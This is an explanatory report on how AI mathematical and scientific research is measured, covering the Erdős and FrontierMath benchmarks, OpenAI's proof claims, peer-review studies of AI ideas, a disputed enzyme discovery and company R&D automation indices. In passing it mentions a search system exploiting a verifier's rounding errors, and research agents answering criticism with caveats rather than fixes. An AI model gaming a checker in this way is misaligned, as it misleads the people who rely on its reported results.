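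Each model got one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had Lean, algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but no internet access or human help. It could either prove or disprove the conjecture. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

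Astra got nearly twice the intended $300 budget because OpenAI had not yet announced its prices, and Epoch AI used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra disproved a third conjecture during the run, but at a true cost of $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score.

They then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved five of the 68 at least once:

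| Problem | What it asks | Outcome | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can a set's largest number be if all its subsets have different sums? | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network be very nearly two-colourable and still need infinitely many colours? | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the pairwise sums of a set of numbers? | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
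| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Which growth rates can occur in networks that avoid a fixed pattern? | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the conjecture is false, because for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

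Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every further attempt, so its score of two successes against none was probably not luck. Without those repeats, the score would usually be weak evidence that one model is better than another. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each, so a single attempt at either would probably fail.

The cost of a solved problem depends on whether you count the failed attempts. The cheapest solution cost $47, but nobody knew beforehand which problem could be solved so cheaply. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each of the two solutions. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions. That total includes 172 completed but unsuccessful attempts at 56 other problems.

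### Why Astra scored 97.6% on another test

In the same month, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of closed-answer problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The set contains 43 problems that professional mathematicians wrote for the test, and Epoch AI had corrected it in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved 13% of the original version.

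OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems that Epoch AI used for scoring, along with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20 from OpenAI. Astra missed so few problems that this access can hardly explain its score.

The gap between 97.6% and 3% exists mainly because every Tier 4 problem already has a known solution. Each problem's author knows that existing methods are enough and that the work takes a reasonable time. Bloom's problems are those still unsolved after mathematicians had worked on most of them for decades and people had spent a year trying AI models on the problems on his website. Nobody knows whether existing methods are enough for any of them.

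The two tests also require different kinds of answer. On Tier 4, the model gives a final answer, such as a number, which a program compares with the correct one. A model that spots a pattern and guesses the right formula gets full marks without proving anything. On FrontierMath Erdős, the model must write a complete proof and translate it into Lean, which can be a huge job. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the geometry conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved in May. The written proof is 18 pages long, but the Lean version takes 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. A model might find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it.

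The First Proof project falls between the two tests. Its organisers used problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but had never published. Thirty expert referees read the solutions, so the solutions did not have to be in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, for seven of the ten problems, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade. This suggests that current systems can often prove results they have never seen, provided that these are about as hard as an ordinary research result.

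The 3% figure was also soon out of date. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. The model behind that release was stronger than Astra and did not have to work within Epoch AI's limits, so the 17 solutions are not a benchmark score.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September, OpenAI first showed what its stronger model could do. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) claims to solve one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

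The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. Versions A and B state that a fluid with no outside force on it always stays smooth. Versions C and D state that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's system proved C and D. It found a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, and whose speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. It is still unknown whether this can happen in a fluid with no outside force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* says that the claim in the published proof is narrower than the one in the announcement.

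About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at the same time. They reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and in that time they exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Astra then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

The agents produced the mathematical argument, but people made most of the decisions about which problem to work on and how to run the search. OpenAI's staff chose the Millennium problems after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them. They gave different versions of the problems to different groups of agents. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

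The rumour concerned two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been working on a related fluid problem. They accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denied. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method to theirs. OpenAI acknowledges that anonymised data from their use of its products could have helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. This is a new form of the contamination problem, because part of an idea could reach a model through somebody's private conversations with it even when there is no published solution to copy.

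The Lean proof can't settle that dispute, and it certifies less than it seemed to. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true. But no computer has checked the argument in the paper, which is what mathematicians would read to learn why the theorem is true.

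### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On the same day, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families, each consisting of a main result with its consequences or alternative proofs. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras.

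About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Human readers have to check the rest, and they soon found mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error broke the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, as Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised fourteen more manuscripts, some to repair proofs and others to clarify conditions.

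Independent mathematicians had checked only part of the collection by December 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports several of their differing opinions. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but with some errors, possibly serious, among those without a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the texts he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era for mathematics.

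These are first impressions from people who each read a few papers. Nobody has published an error rate for a random sample of the manuscripts, which would be more informative. Three withdrawals out of 722 is low, but it includes only the errors found so far.

### What a verifier leaves out

Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem matters, so every test in this area depends on experts to judge importance. Lean would accept a proof that 4,871 times 3 is 14,613, for example. Bloom picked his 68 problems by hand because he thought many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Epoch AI also relies on mathematicians to sort its open problems by significance, according to *About FrontierMath*.

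A correct proof can also be less original than it looks. Scientific American describes a result by Astra whose key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". That sounds like Boden's combinational creativity, which plenty of good human mathematics also shows. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of Astra's five Erdős solutions, and he expects that working out its relation to earlier research will take some time.

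Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why a statement is true as well as establish that it is. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof, 17 million lines long and written in Lean, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified both the statement and the proof within about a day, using several independent checkers. But the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), says that nobody fully understands the proof. Alpöge says that he has not mastered the parts that Claude worked out.

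People can use a theorem they don't understand. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, says OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, has spared him some technical difficulties in his work. He doubts that anyone understands the proof, and nobody had finished checking it when he spoke. His remarks appear in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report.

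A verifier is also useful only after someone has chosen a problem. People chose the problems for AlphaEvolve, FrontierMath Erdős and the Navier–Stokes effort. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, which is harder in much of mathematics. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that working out what to prove is often harder than proving it.

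OpenAI's manuscripts may be a partial exception. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at the company would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specialised or contradicted what experts believed. They suspected the model had posed those questions itself. If it did, that would be better evidence for the Innovator level than another solved conjecture. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about it.

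Companies can also choose which results to announce. In a 2026 lecture quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, Terence Tao complained that "Successes are announced and failures are not." When OpenAI published ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that it had not said how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them. OpenAI disclosed more with its October release, saying that it had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the average published result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service.

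Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives a success rate of about 9%. This is only a rough guide because a family does not always correspond to one problem, some results are only partial progress, and OpenAI published only those it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to list the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the prompts are missing too. An advisory group that OpenAI set up had asked AI companies to disclose them. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell how many hints the model received.

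Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another Millennium problem, the existence of the Yang–Mills theory that physicists use to describe subatomic particles. It has not released the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it and first wants to be convinced that it is correct. Until other people can read the proof, the announcement is not evidence of what the model can do.

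Most fields have no verifier like Lean. If an AI system designs a new antidepressant, testing it properly takes a trial in which hundreds of patients take the drug for months, and nobody can run thousands of those trials in a loop like AlphaEvolve's. Researchers could use a quick substitute, such as a program that predicts how strongly a molecule binds to its target. But the search might then find molecules that score well only because of the program's errors, just as AlphaEvolve exploited rounding errors. A historian with a new explanation for the fall of the Roman Republic has no trial to run and can only try to persuade other historians.

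## Do experts find AI research ideas and papers new and sound?

In fields without a verifier, researchers judge each other's work, as they have for decades for conferences, journals and funding bodies. The obvious test for AI is to put its research through the same process. Experts can judge a proposal before anyone has tried it or judge the finished paper, and the two verdicts may differ a lot.

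### Ideas on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large comparison between research ideas from AI and from people. They paid 49 researchers in natural-language processing $300 each to write up one idea within ten days. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, such as factual accuracy or safety. Every idea had to be a new way of prompting a language model, because such projects need little computing equipment.

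For each human proposal, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one on the same topic. It collected relevant papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style, so reviewers couldn't recognise the AI ones by their wording. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the human and AI proposals apart were right half the time, no better than guessing.

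Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. The human ideas averaged 4.84 out of 10 for novelty, and the agent's top-ranked ideas averaged 5.64. A third set, which Si picked by hand from the agent's output, averaged 5.81. The gap of 0.8 between the first two sets is a little under half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary), so many human ideas still scored higher than many AI ones. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility and slightly higher overall, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

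The researchers did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with their idea during the study, and on average the researchers ranked their idea in about the top 43% of those they had worked on before. Only about 200 of every 4,000 rough ideas the agent generated were distinct, and asking for more mostly produced duplicates. Reviewers couldn't see this repetition because they read only the few ideas that reached the final selection. If a thousand researchers asked the same model for a project, many would presumably get the same one, which would soon stop being new. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing the whole range of AI ideas with the range in published human papers.

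Reviewers can also mistake an old idea for a new one. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to earlier papers to show that an idea wasn't novel, but Gupta and Pruthi later traced a proposal to a source the reviewers had missed.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

A proposal can seem exciting partly because nobody has tried it and found that it fails. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, therefore had 43 researchers each carry out one of the ideas. They assigned 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a paper of at least four pages. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight experts then wrote 181 reviews of the results, again without knowing whether each idea came from a human or an AI.

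| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, and differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four measures, but 43 projects are too few to rule out chance as the cause. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas lost their early advantage, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

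Luck may explain part of the fall. The 24 AI ideas in the follow-up started with an average score of 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for the AI ideas in the full 2024 study. Groups of ideas with unusually high first scores tend to score lower with other reviewers, which could account for perhaps half a point of the 1.9 that the AI ideas lost on effectiveness.

Most of the rest seems to come from what reviewers could see before and after the experiments. Before, they often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards, they could see that it barely beat a simpler one, that it cost a lot to run, or that the researcher had compared it only with weak alternatives. Some AI ideas also required more work than anyone could do in three months. One proposed that native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, and an early reviewer thought this could be a major contribution.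 The researcher who carried it out had to use an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer marked the project down for it. Six AI ideas had their human raters replaced in this way, but Si and colleagues got the same overall result without those six.

Both studies covered only prompting and used a model from 2024, so their scores are out of date. The drop in scores after execution is still a reason to doubt high novelty ratings for a newer model's ideas until someone has tried them.

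### What one accepted paper proves

When an AI system writes a whole paper, that paper can go through ordinary peer review. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released the first version of The AI Scientist in 2024. It started from code templates that people had written. The second version, released in 2025, works without templates and explores many possible experiments, branching out from the more promising ones. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that three of its papers went to a workshop at ICLR, a major AI conference, where the reviewers didn't know who had written them. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers beforehand.

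Sakana's staff had chosen the three papers from a larger number that the system produced. The company also pointed out that workshops accept 60% to 70% of submissions, while the main conferences accept 20% to 30%. Three ordinary workshop submissions would get about two acceptances on average, so one acceptance out of three is no sign of unusual quality, though three papers are too few to measure anything precisely.

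Another company, Intology, reported a more difficult achievement the same year. Its system Zochi had a paper accepted in the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the referees.

Referees often disagree about the same paper. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending some papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. The second figure is higher because most papers are rejected. For example, if each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and they disagree about 250, each has accepted 125 papers that the other rejected, which is half of the papers it accepted.

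Reviewers disagree even more about untested ideas. In their 2024 study, Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and checked how often the groups agreed on whether it was among the best or the worst. The groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the same measure, agreement was 66% for NeurIPS papers in 2021 and 72% for ICLR papers on language models in 2024. The best AI judge Si and colleagues tried matched the human verdicts only 53% of the time.

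A single acceptance therefore shows that a paper had a reasonable chance of getting in, but very little about the system's usual output. If each of a system's papers had a 20% chance and the developer submitted ten, at least one would get in about 89% of the time. AI papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. Acceptance also doesn't prove a paper is correct, since NeurIPS asks referees to examine the main arguments but not to check every line. To judge a system, outsiders need to know how many papers it wrote, how many its developer submitted and how many got in.

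### Giving agents the whole question

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The papers weren't yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. They then asked the original researchers, who had spent months on the questions and knew the subject far better than most referees, to grade the results as conference referees would.

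One question was how the personas a language model can adopt are structured, and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have drifted from the data a prediction model was trained on. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model, powerful processors for experiments and full internet access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired machines that kept crashing and typeset a complete paper. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

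The original researchers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected mainly to the evidence and the writing rather than to a lack of originality. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on data drift, said that the agent had committed a "'proof by example' fallacy" by trying a few signals, finding that they failed and concluding that no such signal could work. The personas paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark, and the graders thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches.

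The experiment logs show how promising starts led to poor papers. The agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the first results were bad. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Each agent could send its draft to another AI agent that acted as a referee. In about fifteen rounds, the referee never recommended acceptance. It found many of the same faults as the human graders, but it listed the serious ones among dozens of minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than fixing the faults. It is unclear how good the referee was, because it might have rejected a good paper too.

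One minor result from the personas agent did interest the original researchers. A language model trained on harmful answers in a narrow subject can start to misbehave in other subjects, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues didn't give a human team the same six days, so we can't tell from the test whether people would have done better. But the faults were hardly matters of taste. Both papers ran over the page limit, for example, and would have been rejected without review. When GPT-5.6 Sol tried one of the questions in OpenAI's harness, it failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including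 Opus 5.

The result applies to open-ended research. Agents do much better when a program can score their progress, and in one case they outperformed a human baseline at using a weak AI model to train a stronger one.

### An enzyme that two groups say they found

An experiment can show whether a claim in biology is true, but not who thought of it first. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a previously unknown enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The gene for this enzyme is next to a second gene of unknown function and a row of short repeated DNA sequences. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic named the system ART, for "array-associated reverse transcriptases".

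Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 candidate enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent then noticed the repeats while reading the raw DNA around one of the genes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude had done most of the work but not all of it. According to his account in Independent en Español's *Anthropic afirma que Claude encontró algo potencialmente transformador en nuestros cuerpos*, people suggested the broad area, Claude found the system and proposed experiments, and people carried them out.

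Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) explains that a 2021 paper on a virus from American pig farms had already identified the enzyme and proposed an RNA molecule that might go with it. That paper did not describe the repeats or the second gene, so Anthropic claims those as new.

Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's experiments confirmed that bacteria make small RNA molecules from the repeats. The experiments have not shown that the enzyme works, that it uses those molecules or that the system can edit genes. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer who read a draft, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and wanted more research. Anthropic has released its results without peer review.

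Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Mestre says he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA more than a year before the announcement. His group had used data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic later analysed. None of this work had been published, but The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude.

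Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, it also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre admits that he can't prove his work was used. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he suggests that Anthropic's scientists might already have known about the sequences and steered Claude towards them with data they had prepared. He thinks it less likely that Claude drew on his drafts.

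Independent discovery is also plausible. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers described similar repeats next to a different family of enzymes, which they had found with an AI model trained only on DNA. Anthropic also showed the ART sequences to seven of its models, and the four most capable noticed the repeats at least 90% of the time when the DNA was in the prompt. Someone who already has the right stretch of DNA therefore hardly needs a leaked thesis to see the pattern. But the test started from sequences Anthropic had already chosen, so it can't show how the original search led to that enzyme.

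A better test would be to give the original instructions and database to an older model, trained before Mestre's group had identified the RNA. If that model found the same system, a leak would not be needed to explain the result, but a failure might only mean that older models are weaker. Testing Mestre's other suspicion would require the full instructions and any data that the biologists had prepared for the agents.

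If every date Mestre gives is right, Mestre found ART first, so in Boden's terms it would be new to Claude but not to history. ART could still count as new under patent law, because Anthropic would be the first to publish it and private drafts are not available to the public.

### How to divide the credit

Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and rank hypotheses, raised a similar question in 2025. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how one family of genetic parasites gets into so many species of bacteria. His team had worked out the answer in the laboratory but had not yet published it. The parasites build their own shells and attach them to tails from different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. The system ranked this explanation first within two days.

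New Scientist then reported that the system had received a 2023 paper in which the same team reported that the parasites steal tails from viruses. The system still had to connect the stolen tails to the range of species. That inference is useful, but much smaller than it seemed to people who didn't know what the system had read. This is also a single case, and Si and colleagues point out that projects of this kind have tested only one or two AI ideas each, too few to say how often such ideas are right.

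Testing by an outside laboratory makes a result more credible but doesn't settle who deserves the credit. In 2026 Anthropic had Claude design binders, which are small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that some of the strongest designs bound several times more tightly than the best published result. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two other companies made and tested the proteins. But Claude worked from a long prompt, and if an expert put years of protein-design know-how into it, that expert would deserve a good share of the credit.

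To divide credit fairly, outsiders need a record of who did what and what information the system already had. The table lists what that record should contain, alongside what Anthropic and Mestre have said about the enzyme.

| What the record should contain | What it would show | The enzyme case |
|---|---|---|
| The full instructions, with dates | Who chose the problem, and how narrowly | Anthropic says it asked for "interesting new examples" of one kind of enzyme |
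| The system's training data and everything it could look up | Whether it could have copied the answer | Anthropic denies training on users' conversations |
| Every run, including failures, and who discarded what | How much depended on luck or human selection | Agents reduced over 200,000 candidates to 20 |
| Every human intervention | How much people steered the work | Anthropic describes only "high-level direction"; Mestre suspects more |
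| Earlier work, published or not, with proof of its date | Who was first | The 2021 paper has the enzyme; Mestre's drafts could show what he knew and when |
| Who designed and ran the tests, and their results | How far the claim has been confirmed | Claude proposed experiments and people ran them; the function is unknown |

Kirgis and colleagues recorded their own interventions. They fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were too hard to read. Readers who think asking for rewrites was too much help can take it into account.

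Even a complete record wouldn't produce a percentage for each contributor. Many journals avoid that problem for human teams by listing who had the idea, who ran the experiments, who analysed the data and so on. They could describe an AI system's part the same way. Most leading journals don't accept an AI system as an author, because an author has to answer for the work if it turns out to be wrong.

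## How do AI companies measure how much of their own research AI does?

AI companies have begun to publish accounts of how much of their research AI does, similar to the accounts journals need of who did what on a paper. The figures are relevant to both of OpenAI's top levels, because an AI company is an organisation whose product is innovation. If AI did all of a company's research, including choosing what to work on, the company would have an AI innovator and much of an autonomous organisation. It could also have each model build a better one, which is known as recursive self-improvement. A high figure might please investors and alarm regulators, so it is hard to guess whether a company would be tempted to overstate or understate it.

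### Anthropic's index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* appeared in September 2026. It introduced a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic works from internal records, including messages on the workplace chat service Slack, and grades the work on a scale that Epoch AI devised. The scale describes how people and AI share a task, and runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the most important levels:

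- **AL0:** AI plays no part.
- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** given only a general prompt, AI does most of the task itself, and a person supervises.
- **AL5, fully autonomous:** AI identifies a problem, works out what needs doing, develops and tests a solution and deploys it, all without human involvement.

Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude either led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work. The company did not find Claude fully autonomous in any area it measured.

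At AL4, a researcher might type, "Find out why last night's training run slowed down, and fix it." Claude reads the logs, traces the fault to one machine, and writes and tests a patch, which the researcher reviews and approves. To reach AL5, Claude would have to notice the slowdown and deploy the patch without anyone asking.

The word "leads" is therefore stronger than the definition supports. The leader of a human research project usually has a large say in choosing the project, but at AL4 a person has already chosen it when writing the prompt. The 26% is evidence that Claude can do many of an organisation's tasks, which is the first reading of the Organisation level. It provides little evidence about whether Claude could set the organisation's direction.

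Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and that there is no standard method. Even an unbiased rater could be wrong, because it has only written records to work from. If two researchers work out the solution over lunch and one then gives Claude a short prompt, the records may make it look as if Claude led the work.

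The rise from under 1% to 26% could also exaggerate how much Claude improved. The share counts tasks that pass a threshold, so if many tasks were just below it in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all above it, much as a slightly easier exam can double the pass rate. The mix of tasks may have changed too. Once an agent is cheap and quick, people give it small jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, which raises Claude's share without taking any work from a person.

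### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defines an intern as a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

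That definition is clearer than anything in OpenAI's five levels, but it doesn't specify a required success rate, so a system that finished only one such task in ten would arguably satisfy it. OpenAI also chose the definition, made the measurements and announced the result.

OpenAI's best evidence comes from real tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose in several bands of difficulty. But humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks take at most a working day, while the definition extends to a few days, and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

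A count of interventions doesn't separate those that direct the agent from those that do part of its task. A researcher might tell the agent to use the newer dataset. The definition allows this kind of direction, and any human intern would need it too. But if the agent has been stuck on a bug for an hour and the researcher finds it, the researcher is doing part of the task.

OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable, since nobody can score them, but much research ends in uncertainty. The remaining tasks are probably the more clear-cut ones, where agents do best.

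The most quoted figure in the announcement is the 3.1 agent-workdays that OpenAI's research organisation used for every human workday by mid-August. This measures running time, so an agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still counts as a full workday. As eWeek points out, the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The same applies to Anthropic's statement that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

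OpenAI's breakdown of what the agents do is more useful for judging the two levels. Again using a scheme from Epoch AI, OpenAI sorted the agents' output tokens into six phases of AI research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output.

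Tokens are a poor measure of planning, because cancelling a project takes one sentence and building one takes thousands of lines. Still, the chart matches OpenAI's description of its own staff, in which people choose what to research, pick out the ideas and results worth following up, and make the final decision on whether to expand, halt or release a system.

The March 2028 goal would not remove those people either. OpenAI describes the automated researcher as a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Whether such a system counts as an innovator depends on how much its supervisors still decide, and if they choose every research question, it is a very capable assistant.

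### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Headlines about AI building AI draw on at least four measurements. One is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Another is the share of work that AI leads, as in the index.

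The third measure is the speed of a single task. The Decoder reports that Claude's speed-up on one task rose from about 3 times to 52 times. The fourth measure is the speed of the whole programme, meaning how fast the company's models improve. An outside estimate from November 2026 puts that at about twice the earlier rate.

| Quantity | Anthropic's figure | How it could rise while the models improved no faster |
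|---|---|---|
| Share of code written | Over 80% in May 2026 | Engineers spend the time they save on checking the code |
| Share of work led | 26% in August 2026 | Claude takes on extra jobs of little value |
| Speed of one task | Up to 52 times | Other tasks hold up the project |
| Speed of the whole programme | About 2 times in October 2026 | It can't, if the measurement is right |

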